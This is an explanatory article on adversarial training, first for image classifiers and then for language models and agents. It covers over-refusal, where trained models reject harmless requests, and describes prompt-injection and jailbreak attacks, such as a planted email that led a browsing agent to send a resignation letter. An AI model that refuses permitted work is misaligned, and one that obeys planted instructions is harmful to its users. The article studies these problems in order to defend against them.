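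The maximum and the average make up the worst-case loss from the previous section, where $\delta$ is the permitted change and $\mathcal{D}$ is the data distribution. The inner maximisation is an attack, and the outer minimisation is training, which looks for parameters $\theta$ that keep this loss low. If the minimised loss is close to zero, hardly any permitted change to a typical image can fool the model, whatever attack produced it.

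### The training loop

For a deep network, nobody can compute the inner maximum exactly in reasonable time, so adversarial training puts an attack in its place. With PGD, the loop runs as follows:

1. Draw a batch of images with their correct labels.
2. Attack each image, holding the model's current parameters fixed.
3. Pair each attacked image with the label of the original, so that an altered cat is still labelled "cat".
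4. Compute the average loss on the attacked images and change the parameters slightly to lower it.
5. Draw the next batch and repeat, now attacking the updated model.

Adversarial training takes much more computation than ordinary training because it runs an attack on every batch. A seven-step attack needs seven gradient computations per batch, in addition to the one that ordinary training uses to update the model.

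Training on adversarial examples works much better than training on random noise, although noise takes less computation to generate. Goodfellow and colleagues trained a model on a mixture of clean digits and digits altered with the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which reduced its error rate under FGSM from 89.4% to 17.9%. When they instead trained on digits altered with random noise of the same size, the error rate was still 86% to 90%. Most random changes hardly affect the loss, so the model learns little from them.

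### What Danskin's theorem contributes

Step 4 treats the attacked image as fixed, although the best attack changes whenever the parameters do. A theorem that Danskin published in 1967 explains why this can be legitimate. Write $\phi(\theta)$ for the worst-case loss on one image. If a single change $\delta^*$ achieves the maximum, then

$$\nabla\phi(\theta)=\nabla_\theta L(\theta,\,x+\delta^*,\,y).$$

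The gradient of the loss at the best attack $\delta^*$ is the gradient of the worst-case loss. After an update, the attacker may be able to raise the loss by adjusting $\delta^*$, but if the update is small enough, this increase is negligible compared with the update's effect on the loss.

The theorem assumes that the perturbation set is compact (closed and bounded, for pixel changes), that the loss changes smoothly with the parameters and that the attack has found the true maximum. In common networks the loss is not smooth everywhere, and PGD finds only an approximate maximum. *Adversarial Robustness Against the Union of Multiple Perturbation Models* (2019) notes that the theorem does not strictly apply to adversarial training because the maximum is approximate. Mądry and colleagues acknowledged both problems and relied on experiments, in which the loss on attacked images fell steadily during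 training.

Ties between attacks cause a further problem. Mądry and colleagues had derived a corollary that a step against the gradient at any attack that maximizes the loss lowers the worst-case loss. *Finding Actual Descent Directions for Adversarial Training* (Latorre et al., 2023) gave a counterexample. In a simpler one, a model has two parameters, $a$ and $b$, and only two attacks are possible. The loss is $1+a$ under the first attack and $1-a+b$ under the second. At $a=b=0$ both losses are 1, so both attacks maximize the loss. If the training loop picks the first, the gradient step lowers $a$. Lowering $a$ by 0.1 reduces the first loss to 0.9 but raises the second to 1.1, so the worst-case loss rises. Lowering $b$ by 0.3 as well would have reduced the losses to 0.9 and 0.8.

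The remedy is to compute the gradients for several attacks and combine them into a direction that helps against all of them. *Extreme Miscalibration and the Illusion of Adversarial Robustness* (2024) adapts this idea to text models. In the image experiments of Latorre et al., the method made robustness rise faster early in training, but ordinary PGD training performed better on a common type of network. Latorre et al. say that current theory cannot explain why, so the theorem is better seen as a motivation for the method than as a guarantee.

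### The linear case

For a linear classifier with two classes, the inner maximum has an exact formula. Let the label $y$ be $+1$ or $-1$ and the score be $w^\top x+b$. The margin is $y(w^\top x+b)$, which is positive when the classifier is right. The usual loss is

$$L=\log\big(1+e^{-\text{margin}}\big),$$

which falls as the margin grows, so the attacker wants to make the margin as small as possible. Changing the input by $\delta$ changes the margin by

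$$y\,w^\top\delta=\sum_i y\,w_i\,\delta_i .$$

If no input may move by more than $\epsilon$, each term can fall to $-\epsilon|w_i|$ at the lowest. The attacker reaches this value for every term at once by choosing $\delta_i=-\epsilon\,y\,\operatorname{sign}(w_i)$. The worst-case loss is therefore

$$\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le\epsilon}L=\log\Big(1+e^{-\left(y(w^\top x+b)\,-\,\epsilon\sum_i|w_i|\right)}\Big).$$

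This is the ordinary loss with the margin reduced by $\epsilon$ times the sum of the absolute weights. For the cat classifier from the first section, whose absolute weights sum to 100, the attack with $\epsilon=0.02$ raises the loss from 0.20 to 0.97.

The formula also shows how adversarial training changes the weights. Suppose one input averages +0.01 for cats and −0.01 for everything else. A weight of 0.1 on this input raises the average margin by 0.001 on clean images but lowers it by 0.002 under attack. Ordinary training would use the input, while adversarial training tends to push its weight to zero.

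$L^1$ weight decay, a common way to keep weights small, adds a multiple of the same sum to the loss. Goodfellow and colleagues note that adversarial training instead puts the sum inside the loss function, so its effect fades once the margins are large, while weight decay keeps penalising the weights. In their experiments on handwritten digits, adversarial training worked well with $\epsilon=0.25$, but even a weight-decay coefficient of 0.0025 on the first layer was too large for the network to fit its training data.

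### Results on images

Mądry and colleagues' network for handwritten digits was 89.3% accurate under their hardest PGD test, in which each pixel could change by up to 0.3 on a scale from 0 to 1. The CIFAR-10 network from the first section was 45.8% accurate when each pixel could change by up to 8 brightness steps. Both results depended on large networks. Small networks trained against PGD sometimes gave every image the same label, although the same networks classified images accurately after ordinary training.

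RobustBench, a public leaderboard, records the progress made since then. It runs AutoAttack on every model and lowers a model's score if somebody finds a better attack. Mądry and colleagues' method scores 44.04% there on CIFAR-10. In April 2026, the record under the same limit of 8 steps was 73.71%, with 93.68% accuracy on clean images. *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026) still ranked the record-holding work first in June.

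Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024) describe the record model in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*. They kept the basic loop, with ten PGD steps per image, but used a much larger network, 300 million generated images and more than $10^{21}$ arithmetic operations. They also replaced the plain loss with TRADES, which adds the loss on the clean image to a penalty for any difference between the model's predictions on the clean and attacked versions.

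MeanSparse, a variant of this model, adds an operation to the trained network. It at first seemed more robust than the original, with 75.28% accuracy under AutoAttack. An attack that works around the added operation when computing gradients reduced its accuracy to 73.10%, below the original model's. MeanSparse still ranks first when models are compared by AutoAttack alone.

More computation will probably not solve the problem. Bartoldson and colleagues fitted curves to many training runs and predicted that robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 would level off near 90%. Even reaching that level with current methods would take about $10^{30}$ operations, or about 3,000 years on 25,000 of the leading chips of 2024. In a small study, people also scored around 90% on the attacked images, because about a tenth of the images no longer looked like their original class. Part of the gap to perfect accuracy therefore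 exists because some of the allowed perturbations change what the picture shows.

### Training against a weak attack

Training against a one-step attack such as FGSM takes less computation than training against PGD, but the resulting network may not resist PGD. A network that Mądry and colleagues trained against FGSM correctly classified 90.3% of clean images, 95.1% of images altered with FGSM, and 0.0% of images altered with PGD.

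Oddly, the attack improved the network's accuracy. Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016) had found the same effect in *Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale* and called it label leaking. FGSM uses the correct label to decide which way to move each pixel, so the resulting pattern contains information about the label. A model trained on enough of these patterns can learn to predict the label from them, but this doesn't help it against any other attack.

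Kurakin and colleagues recommended training with one-step attacks that do not use the correct label. This removed the label leak but did not make the model robust to stronger attacks. On ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, training against such an attack raised accuracy under that attack from 27.2% to 74.5% when each pixel value could change by at most 8 on a scale of 0 to 255. Against an iterative version of the attack, the trained model's accuracy was 3.0%, compared with 1.8% for an ordinary model.

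Wong, Rice and Kolter (2020), in *Fast is better than free*, found that one-step training could work after all if the attack started from a random point in the perturbation set. These are some of their results on CIFAR-10:

| Training attack | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under PGD | Training time |
|---|---|---|---|
| One step of size 8, no random start | 85.18% | 0.00% | 12 minutes |
| One step of size 8, random start | 85.32% | 44.01% | 12 minutes |
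| One step of size 10, random start | 83.81% | 46.06% | 12 minutes |
| One step of size 16, random start | 86.05% | 0.00% | 12 minutes |
| PGD with seven steps | 82.46% | 50.69% | 69 minutes |

The zeros are cases of what Wong and colleagues named catastrophic overfitting, in which a model becomes fairly robust, then loses nearly all its robustness within one epoch (one pass through the training data). In one run reported in *Understanding and Improving Fast Adversarial Training* (Andriushchenko and Flammarion, 2020), accuracy under PGD dropped from 40.1% to 0.0% around epoch 23. Accuracy under FGSM, the attack used in training, jumped from 43.5% to 86.7% at the same time, so testing with FGSM alone would have suggested that the model had improved.

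FGSM finds the best attack if the gradient is the same everywhere in the perturbation set. This is roughly true early in training. Later, the network becomes strongly curved around the images, so a full step in the initial direction no longer leads to a high loss. Many adversarial examples remain, but FGSM no longer finds them, so the model stops learning from them. Training has therefore caused gradient masking, even though nobody designed the model to hide its gradients.

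The random start helps mainly because it makes the average change smaller, and a straight-line approximation is more accurate over short distances. Andriushchenko and Flammarion got almost the same robustness without any randomness by reducing the step size from 8 to 7. Even with a random start and the recommended settings, training worked only up to a limit of 9 brightness steps and failed completely at 10. They proposed a penalty that keeps the gradients within the perturbation set aligned, which prevented the collapse in their tests.

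Pan (2026), in *Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See*, recorded the collapse in more detail by saving the model every 100 batches. Between two successive saves, accuracy under PGD fell from 44% to 11%, while clean accuracy rose from 73% to 80%. Pan then moved the parameters in a straight line from a running average of their earlier values, which was still robust, to their values after the collapse. The training loss varied by at most 7.5% along this line, but 69% to 77% of the robustness disappeared. Training could not undo the damage because the loss of robustness barely affected the training objective.

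Pan's fix is to run PGD on a separate validation set after each epoch and reset the parameters to their running average if robustness has dropped too far. Combined with a stronger one-step method, the reset prevented the collapse in every run, whereas half of the CIFAR-10 runs without it collapsed. The reset doesn't prevent collapse in plain FGSM training, where the average drifts too. *Unveiling the Backdoor Mechanism Hidden Behind Catastrophic Overfitting in Fast Adversarial Training* (2026) offers a different explanation for the collapse, closer to label leaking. It compares the training attack's pattern to a backdoor trigger, which makes a backdoored model give a particular answer whenever the trigger appears.

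### Robust overfitting

A strong training attack prevents this sudden collapse but not a slower decline in robustness. Rice, Wong and Kolter (2020), in *Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning*, repeated Mądry and colleagues' CIFAR-10 training and measured the error rate under PGD on test images throughout. The error rate fell to a low of 43.2% soon after they first reduced the size of the parameter updates, then climbed to 51.4% by the end of training, even as the loss on attacked training images kept falling. On ImageNet the error rate rose from 62.7% to 85.5%.

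In robust overfitting, a model learns to resist attacks on its training images, but as training continues, that resistance carries over less and less to new images. Longer training usually does little harm in ordinary deep learning, so researchers had become used to training for as long as possible.

The simplest remedy is to stop training early, or to keep the saved version that does best under attack on validation images. Goodfellow and colleagues did something similar in 2014, when they noticed that the error rate on clean validation images was flat while the error rate on attacked ones was still changing. Rice and colleagues found that early stopping brought plain PGD training level with TRADES, whose reported error rate was 43.4%. They also found that most other published improvements since 2017 were no larger than the gain from early stopping, so some apparent progress in training methods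 had come from stopping at a better time.

Other standard remedies for overfitting, such as penalising large weights, did no better than early stopping. Only adding unlabelled images did better, though the results then varied a lot from one epoch to the next. More data seems to help, which is one reason the record model used so many generated images.

Robey, Latorre and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Training Should Be Cast as a Non-Zero-Sum Game*, instead attribute robust overfitting to the min-max objective. The training attack maximises the substitute loss, which does not always produce the error an attacker wants, as in the three-class example in the previous section. They have the attack target errors directly while the model still minimises the usual loss, and report that this eliminates robust overfitting.

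Adversarial training can give lower robust accuracy than ordinary training when there are very few training images. Clarysse et al. (2023), in *Why Adversarial Training Can Hurt Robust Accuracy*, proved this for a linear problem and found it on standard image datasets. The effect occurred with visible attacks that remove information about the class, for example by covering part of the object.

### Attacks outside the trained perturbation set

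The training objective includes only the changes in $S$, so it does not reward resistance to other changes. Kurakin and colleagues found that a network trained with one fixed value of $\epsilon$ became robust only at that value, and recommended choosing $\epsilon$ at random for each image. Mądry and colleagues trained networks against PGD that also resisted smaller changes, but the accuracy of their digit classifier fell sharply when the limit was slightly above 0.3, the value used in training.

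They examined this network and found that its first layer had become a set of thresholds. Any pixel darker than a certain level came out as zero, so small changes to dark pixels had no effect. This is a sensible way to resist small changes to nearly black-and-white images, but it would not help against rotation or on photographs with many intermediate shades.

Different distance measures also permit different attacks. An $\ell_2$ limit applies to the square root of the sum of the squared changes, so it allows a large change to a few pixels, which an $\ell_\infty$ limit does not. *Adversarial Robustness Against the Union of Multiple Perturbation Models* therefore includes several kinds of change in the training attack.

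*Auto-ART* (2026) tested ten models from RobustBench under several distance measures and reports an average worst-case gap of 23.5 percentage points. This fits the other evidence, but the exact figure needs some caution because the paper lists one model's robust accuracy as 64.58%, while RobustBench lists it as 60.73%.

### The cost in ordinary accuracy

Adversarially trained models usually make more mistakes on clean inputs. Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2018), in *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy*, argued that this can be unavoidable, even with unlimited data. Their example has two equally common classes, one strong feature and many weak ones. The strong feature gives the correct class, say, 95% of the time, and the attacker can't change it enough to matter. Each weak feature is mostly noise but is slightly correlated with the correct class.

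Suppose there are 10,000 weak features, each with an average of +0.03 for one class and −0.03 for the other, and a standard deviation of 1. The mean of all 10,000 features has a standard deviation of 0.01, so a classifier that uses the sign of this mean is right 99.9% of the time. An attacker who can move each feature by 0.06 can swap the averages of the two classes, which makes the classifier wrong 99.9% of the time. A classifier that uses only the strong feature is right 95% of the time with or without the attack.

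The theorem covers every possible classifier. If the strong feature is right with probability $p$ and a classifier's clean accuracy is at least $1-\delta$ (where $\delta$ is now an error rate), its robust accuracy is at most

$$\frac{p}{1-p}\,\delta .$$

With $p=0.95$, a classifier with 99% clean accuracy can have a robust accuracy of at most 19%. Adversarial training makes the classifier stop using the weak features for the same reason as in the linear case, where the attack could change some inputs by more than they differed between the classes, so using them hurt more than it helped.

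Real images may not be like this. In *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*, Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020) measured the distances between images of different classes in common datasets. In CIFAR-10, even the closest pair differed by about 50 brightness steps in at least one pixel. An attacker who can change each pixel by at most 8 steps therefore cannot make images from two classes identical, so some classifier could in principle be perfectly accurate and perfectly robust on these images. On this view, the trade-off comes from current training methods and limited data.

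That reply shows that such a classifier exists, but not that anyone can learn it from 50,000 training images. It also doesn't show that the classifier's answers would make sense to people, because Bartoldson and colleagues found that some attacked images stop looking like their original class.

Early experiments gave mixed results. Goodfellow and colleagues' adversarial training reduced error on clean digits from 0.94% to 0.84%, while Kurakin and colleagues' lowered clean accuracy on ImageNet by less than one percentage point. Kurakin and colleagues suggested that adversarial training helps when a model is overfitting a small dataset and hurts when it is underfitting a large one. But both groups trained against one-step attacks, which are much easier for a model to resist than PGD.

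*VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) shows the loss of accuracy more clearly by comparing 186 models from RobustBench with ordinary models. The robust models that had an ordinary counterpart with exactly the same network design were on average 7.9 points less accurate than that counterpart on CIFAR-10 and 8.5 points less accurate on ImageNet. On CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes, the gap was 14.0 points, though only ten models had an exact match. Published baselines differ in their training recipes and data, so adversarial training may not account for the whole gap.

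For the best models, the loss in clean accuracy depends heavily on which ordinary model they are compared with. On clean images, the record CIFAR-10 model is only 1.1 points less accurate than the ordinary network on RobustBench, but 5.8 points less accurate than the best ordinary model that Bunzel lists. It also needed a larger network and far more data than the ordinary RobustBench network.

Much recent work tries to reduce the trade-off. *Robust Alignment* (2026) compares such methods on CIFAR-100. With a small network, one established method reaches 54.1% clean and 25.2% robust accuracy, while Bunzel reports 72.9% clean accuracy for an ordinary network of the same design. MixedNUTS instead blends a robust classifier with an ordinary one. On CIFAR-10 it reaches 95.19% clean accuracy, but its robust accuracy is 69.71%, four points below the record.

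### What changes for language models

The training loop is in principle the same for a language model, but each step is harder. An attacker can change a pixel's value slightly in the direction of the gradient, but text consists of separate words or word fragments, with nothing halfway between "cat" and "car". The attacker can use the gradient to find promising replacements but still has to try them. Ten PGD steps are enough to train an image classifier, whereas the search attack in *The Attacker Moves Second* could use up to 800 queries per scenario. One way to avoid this search is latent adversarial training, which perturbs the model's internal activations instead of its text.

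Training a large language model is already expensive, and adversarial training adds to the expense. Bartoldson and colleagues note that several research groups have questioned whether it is a practical way to make these models robust.

Supplying the correct output is also difficult when the example is a prompt. An attacked photograph keeps its original label, but a person or another model has to write a whole response to an attacked prompt. For a prompt injection, the response should complete the user's task and ignore the planted instruction. For a jailbreak, the response is usually a refusal, but the trainer must decide which requests deserve a partial answer.

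If the training data consist only of attacks paired with refusals, a model can get a low loss by refusing everything, much as the small image networks gave every picture the same label. A milder version is over-refusal, where the model rejects harmless requests that look like attacks, such as a question about how to kill a frozen computer process. Suppose one request in 10,000 is a jailbreak attempt. If training raises the refusal rate on harmless requests by one percentage point, the model wrongly refuses about 100 more requests for every jailbreak attempt it receives. Trainers therefore add harmless requests paired with helpful answers, including some requests that resemble the attacks.

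Mazeika, Phan and colleagues (2024) ran a text version of the loop in *HarmBench*. Their method, R2D2, keeps a pool of attack prompts and improves some of them against the current model at each training step, using gradients to choose which word fragments to swap. It trains the model to refuse these prompts and also trains it on ordinary conversations to preserve its usefulness. The resulting model was much more resistant to gradient attacks. The gain was smaller against attacks in which another language model rewrites the request in fluent prose, because these were least like the training attack.

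### Fixed and regenerated attacks

Attacks collected once and reused throughout training become less useful as the model improves, although reusing them would take much less computation than generating new ones. Once a model has become somewhat robust, it correctly classifies most attacks made for a weaker model. In Mądry and colleagues' CIFAR-10 experiments, a robust network classified 86.0% of images correctly when PGD had attacked a separate, ordinary network, but only 50.0% when PGD attacked the robust network itself.

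In *The Attacker Moves Second*, language models defended by training on attacks prepared in advance did well against familiar attacks but failed against new ones. The paper does not include a test of the same models retrained on regenerated attacks, so it does not show how much regeneration would have helped.

Liu, Jiang and colleagues (2025) made a more direct comparison in *Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models*. One model alternates between writing attacks and responding to them, and a second model scores the results, so both attacker and defender change during training. This defender did better on safety benchmarks than one trained against a fixed attacker. The result supports regenerating attacks during training, but the benchmarks consist largely of fixed prompts, so they are weak evidence of how the defender would perform against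 an attacker who adapts to the finished model.

Developers can also regenerate attacks between rounds of training instead of at every step, as OpenAI does with an automated attacker for its browsing agent. Google trained Gemini 2.5 on prompt injections from an automated attacker, and Shi, Lin and colleagues (2025) found in *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* that this made the model harder to attack. But the search attack in *The Attacker Moves Second* later succeeded in every scenario against Gemini 2.5 Pro when the model had no additional defences.

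Training on fresh attacks is also not enough if the attacks are weak. FGSM training computes a new attack on the current model for every batch, and it still ends in catastrophic overfitting. Pan detected the overfitting with a ten-step attack on validation images. A three-step attack would not have revealed it, because accuracy under that attack rose to 86% as the model lost its robustness.

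## How an example for testing differs from an example for training

An altered photograph that fools a classifier can be used for testing or training, but the two uses call for different ways of searching for such examples. A tester wants to know whether a claim about one finished model is false, while a trainer wants to change a model so that it handles inputs nobody has tried yet.

| Criterion | Testing | Training |
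|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Refute a claim about a finished model | Change how the model treats inputs it has not met |
| Strength of each attack | As strong as the tester can make it | Strong enough to keep finding errors in the current model |
| Cost | High per input, paid once per model | Low per visit, paid at every visit |
| Number and variety | A single success can be enough; variety helps to find it | Many varied examples |
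| Correct output | A way to recognise failure is enough | The correct output itself, or a score that rewards it |
| When the search stops | At the first success, or when more effort no longer helps | After a few steps, whatever the result |
| If the attack succeeds | The model has a weakness | The trainer has a useful example |
| If the attack fails | A weakness may remain | The model may be robust, or the attack too weak |

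### Refuting a claim and teaching a rule

Suppose a developer claims that a classifier labels a certain photograph correctly under every change of up to 8 brightness steps per pixel. One wrongly labelled version within that limit refutes the claim, however long it took to find. Most published claims are percentages, which take more counterexamples to refute. To refute a claim of 60% robust accuracy on 10,000 test images, an attacker must show errors on more than 4,000 of them, including any that the model mislabels without a change.

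A failed attack is much weaker evidence than a successful one, because attacks give only an upper bound on robust accuracy. *The Attacker Moves Second* argues that the most evaluators can do empirically is try hard to break a defence and fail.

A single counterexample is of little use for training. A model can learn to label one altered photograph correctly and still fail on another, or on the same photograph altered slightly differently. Training helps only if the model learns something that many examples have in common. For an agent (a language model that takes actions with tools), this might be a habit of ignoring instructions that did not come from the user.

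Testers need variety too, because they do not know in advance which attack will work. *ToolHazard* (Mou, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested agents with six ways of presenting a planted instruction. Against GPT-4.1, one succeeded 1.18% of the time and another 75.57%. The presentation that worked best against GPT-4.1 succeeded 32.56% of the time against Gemini 3.1 Pro, while a different one succeeded 63.20% of the time. A tester who tried only one presentation could have found GPT-4.1 almost fully resistant or highly vulnerable, depending on which one they chose. A tester can try all six and report the highest success rate, but a trainer has to get the model to resist all of them at once.

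### Two budgets

CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training images and 10,000 test images. If the training loop visits every training image 100 times and attacks it with 10 PGD steps per visit, the attacks take

$$50{,}000 \times 100 \times 10 = 50 \text{ million}$$

gradient computations. Updating the parameters takes another 5 million if we count one per image and visit. A tester who spends 500 steps on each test image needs

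$$10{,}000 \times 500 = 5 \text{ million}.$$

Training therefore spends ten times as much on attacks in total, and testing spends fifty times as much on each attack.

A training image receives 1,000 attack steps over its 100 visits, twice as many as a test image. These steps do not amount to one strong attack, because each visit starts a new search against a model whose parameters have changed since the previous visit.

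Swapping the budgets would make little sense. With 500 steps per visit, the training attacks would take 2.5 billion computations. With 10 steps per image, the test would take 4.9 million fewer computations, a reduction of less than a tenth of what the training attacks use at 10 steps per visit, and its result would be much less trustworthy. According to Google's *How we estimate the risk from prompt injection attacks on AI systems*, test attacks should be as strong as possible because weak ones are a poor measure of how susceptible a system is.

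The tester can save some work by stopping on each image as soon as the model gets it wrong. Suppose the model misclassifies 1,500 of the 10,000 images without any attack, another 3,500 after an average of 20 attack steps, and the remaining 5,000 never. The test then takes about 2.6 million computations, 97% of them on the remaining 5,000.

The Alan Turing Institute's *Adversarial Training Evaluation* reports that adversarial training takes 2 to 10 times as long as standard training. This example is slightly above that range because it needs eleven gradient computations per training visit instead of the usual one.

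Attacks on text can take far more computation. GCG, a widely used gradient attack on language models, takes 500 steps of 512 queries each, or 256,000 queries, to optimise a suffix of only 20 word fragments. Attacking 100 prompts this way for a test takes 25.6 million queries, while rerunning the attack on 10,000 prompts in each of three passes through the training data would take 7.7 billion. People who train language models therefore look for shortcuts. R2D2, for example, keeps a pool of prompts that carry over from one training step to the next.

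### When to stop, and what to check

*Risk Under Pressure* (2026) reports how much computation an attacker needs to reach a 50% risk of a successful jailbreak, instead of only the success rate at a fixed stopping point. For the base version of Tulu 3, an open language model, the most efficient of three attacks needed 9.2 trillion arithmetic operations. After the model was trained on example responses, the same attack needed 52.4 trillion. The other two attacks never reached 50% on the trained model, but they succeeded 31% and 42% of the time after ten steps. A reader told only that they never reached 50% could easily overestimate the model's safety.

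In training, the search can stop before the attack has succeeded. The training loop uses whatever input the last search step produced, and an input that brings the model close to an error can still be useful for training.

Training also requires knowing more about the right answer than testing does. In Google's example, a user asks an agent to summarise an email that contains a planted instruction to disclose sensitive information. The tester only has to check whether the agent disclosed the information. The trainer has to supply the summary the agent should have written, or at least a score that is high for a good one, because a score based only on whether the attack failed would also reward an agent that refused to open any email.

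This difference shrinks when developers use reinforcement learning, which adjusts a model according to scores for its own outputs. Anthropic uses reinforcement learning to train its Claude models to resist prompt injection. Mou and colleagues had a language model write small programs that inspect the simulated system after the agent has finished. Some check whether the attacker's action took place, and others check whether the agent completed the user's task. Programs like these can grade a test or provide the reward in training. Unlike a test, though, training always needs the programs that check the user's task.

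### The Gemini study

Shi and colleagues at Google used automated attacks both to train Gemini 2.5 against prompt injections and to test it.

Google DeepMind's *Advancing Gemini's security safeguards* (2025) explains how the team made the training data. The team ran attack programs on a large set of realistic scenarios, producing injections that obtained sensitive information. It then trained the model further on these scenarios, with responses that ignored the planted instruction and carried out the user's original request.

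The tests included a tool that did not appear in the adversarial training data, but Shi and colleagues acknowledge that they used the same attack algorithms in training and testing.

Injections optimised on Gemini 2.0 had a success rate of 92% on that model and 18% on Gemini 2.5. It is hard to say how much of this fall came from adversarial training, because attacks often work less well on a model other than the one they were made for. In *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?*, for example, Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026) released 95 injections that had worked on Qwen, an open model, but on none of the closed models they tested. Some of the fall would therefore probably have happened without any adversarial training. Gemini 2.5 also differed from Gemini 2.0 in many other ways.

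When the attack programs optimised their injections against Gemini 2.5 itself, it did better than the old model in only some cases. Google DeepMind reports that the training lowered attack success without significantly affecting normal tasks. But one adaptive attack still succeeded 94.6% of the time with the tool that was absent from training. Google DeepMind concedes that no model is completely immune and says it aims to make attacks harder and more expensive.

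Because the training and test algorithms overlap, Gemini may have learned to recognise the style of injection they produce, and the improvements may not carry over to other attacks. The overlap does not weaken the bad result, the 94.6%, because training against the same algorithms should, if anything, have made the model look better. The model may have failed because the tool was unfamiliar, because the attacker had optimised the injections against the new model, or both, and this one figure is not enough to separate the two effects. A cleaner comparison would run the same adaptive attack on one model before and after adversarial training, with a familiar tool and an unfamiliar one.

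### Four degrees of separation

"Held out" can therefore mean several things, and a test supports a different claim depending on what the developers kept out of training.

| Separation | What the developers keep out of training | What a good result supports |
|---|---|---|
| New inputs | The particular photographs, emails or prompts | The model has done more than memorise its training examples |
| New situations | Whole tasks, tools or websites | Its resistance carries over to settings in which it has not practised |
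| New attack methods | The algorithms or strategies that produce the attacks | Its resistance does not depend on the habits of one method |
| New attackers | People or programs from outside the training effort, who choose their own methods | It withstood attackers whom the trainers did not direct, within a stated budget |

The usual test of an image classifier uses new photographs, but the attack is often PGD, the same method used in training. A classifier can still fail this test because of robust overfitting, in which the resistance it learned on the training photographs doesn't carry over to new ones.

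To test a model in new situations, developers have to divide the data by setting. Mou and colleagues generated 191 simulated systems with tools, set 51 aside for testing, and then discarded those in which an attacker could not reach the agent. This left 60 systems for training and 28 for testing, with no system in both sets. The same program generated all of them from the same two collections of tasks, so the test systems could still be much more like the training systems than like a real company's software.

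In June 2026, Anthropic tested Claude Sonnet 5 in 129 browser environments that never appeared in training. Professional red-teamers supplied the attacks, with ten attempts per environment. Without extra safeguards, 0.93% of attempts succeeded, and at least one attempt succeeded in 9 environments. For the earlier Claude Sonnet 4.6, the figures were 50.7% and 98 environments. This is good evidence that the newer model's resistance carries over to unfamiliar websites. The red-teamers also count as new attackers only if their earlier work had not gone into training.

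A new attack method may either search the same perturbation set as the training attack or make changes that the training objective never covered. A model that had fully met its training objective would resist the first kind. Kang, Sun and colleagues (2019), in *Testing Robustness Against Unforeseen Adversaries*, tested ImageNet classifiers against the second kind, partly with four attacks they invented for the purpose. The defences of the time provided little robustness against them.

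*Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models* (2026) reports uneven results for models that score texts, such as those that rank search results. Training against attacks that swap words made other swapping attacks harder, but did not reliably help against attacks that insert new content. Training on inserted content worked best against insertions and usually helped less with swaps. But for reward models, which score a language model's responses, training on insertions protected against swaps better than PGD training did. One could not have safely predicted these results from the training method alone.

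Mou and colleagues also left three of their six ways of presenting an injection out of training. Training on the other three reduced the attack success rate on the three left out from 37.19% to 26.92%, so some of the resistance carried over.

New attackers have to come from outside. Dziemian and colleagues ran a public competition in which 464 people made about 272,000 attempts on 13 models, and every model failed some of the time. The share of attempts that succeeded ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, which belongs to a model line that Google had trained against injections. For each model, successes grew roughly in proportion to attempts, so the attackers showed no sign of running out of ideas by the end. They had an advantage over most real attackers because they could see the conversation before writing the injection.

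### More separation does not always mean a harder test

A test can use new attack methods in situations familiar from training. *CoDeL* (2026) describes a defender trained on AgentDojo, a benchmark for agents with tools, against an attacker that changes along with it. The defender then faced two sets of adaptive attacks without retraining. Attacks in the first set succeeded 8.1% of the time, compared with 18.9% against the next best defence, MetaSecAlign. In the second set, the rates were 12.4% and 17.45%. The attacks were new to the defender, but both sets are built on AgentDojo, so the results are weak evidence of how it would handle unfamiliar tools.

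A new attack can still be weak. The first of these two sets comes from *AutoDojo* (2026), which deliberately uses few queries to adapt its injections to a defence. That is enough to expose some defences. When the detector PIGuard protected GPT-4o mini, it blocked every fixed injection, but AutoDojo's adapted injections succeeded 28.0% of the time. Against MetaSecAlign, however, *CoDeL* reports a success rate of 18.9% for AutoDojo, while the search attack in *The Attacker Moves Second* reached 96%. The set-ups differ, so the gap is not an exact comparison of the two attacks, but it suggests that a stronger attacker would also raise CoDeL's 8.1%, perhaps by a lot.

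Designers can also adjust a defence until it withstands a standard attack, so *RobustBench* (2020), the paper that introduced the leaderboard, invites adaptive attacks from outside researchers.

### When a test attack becomes a repair

Examples for testing are hardest to distinguish from examples for training when a developer builds an attacker to find failures and then trains on whatever it finds. OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) describes such a system for the web agent in the Atlas browser.

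The attacker is a language model that OpenAI trained with reinforcement learning. Before it settles on an injection, it can send drafts to a simulator, which returns the target agent's actions and reasoning. Outside attackers cannot see that reasoning. In one case, the attacker placed an email in the user's inbox. When the user later asked for an out-of-office reply, the agent read the email and sent the user's chief executive a resignation letter instead. OpenAI trains new versions of the agent against the attacker, prioritizing the attacks that currently work.

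By the criteria in the first table, the resignation email is a test example for the old agent and a training example for the new one. It shows that the old agent does not reliably ignore planted instructions, and it remains evidence of that after OpenAI has trained on it. If the new agent resists the same email, OpenAI has learned little more than that the repair worked for that email. Testing the new agent more broadly requires a new search for attacks against it.

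It is harder to say how separate that new search would be if OpenAI used the same attacker. A fixed algorithm would supply only new inputs, but an attacker that learns can also change its strategy. OpenAI reports that this one found strategies that had not appeared in its human red-teaming or in outside reports. With more training against the repaired agent, it might well find what amounts to a new method. But it would still miss any kinds of attack it had missed before, and the agent would not have been trained against those, so an independent attacker is the better check.

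Selecting attacks because they succeeded can also distort measurement. Language models often respond differently to the same input on different runs. Imagine 1,000 injections that each succeed 10% of the time. On the first run, about 100 succeed, and the developer collects these for training. If the developer runs those 100 again before any training, only about 10 succeed. The measured success rate has fallen from 100% to 10%, although the agent hasn't changed. It is sensible to train on current failures, but to measure the improvement, the developer should rerun the attacks on the old agent as well as the new one.

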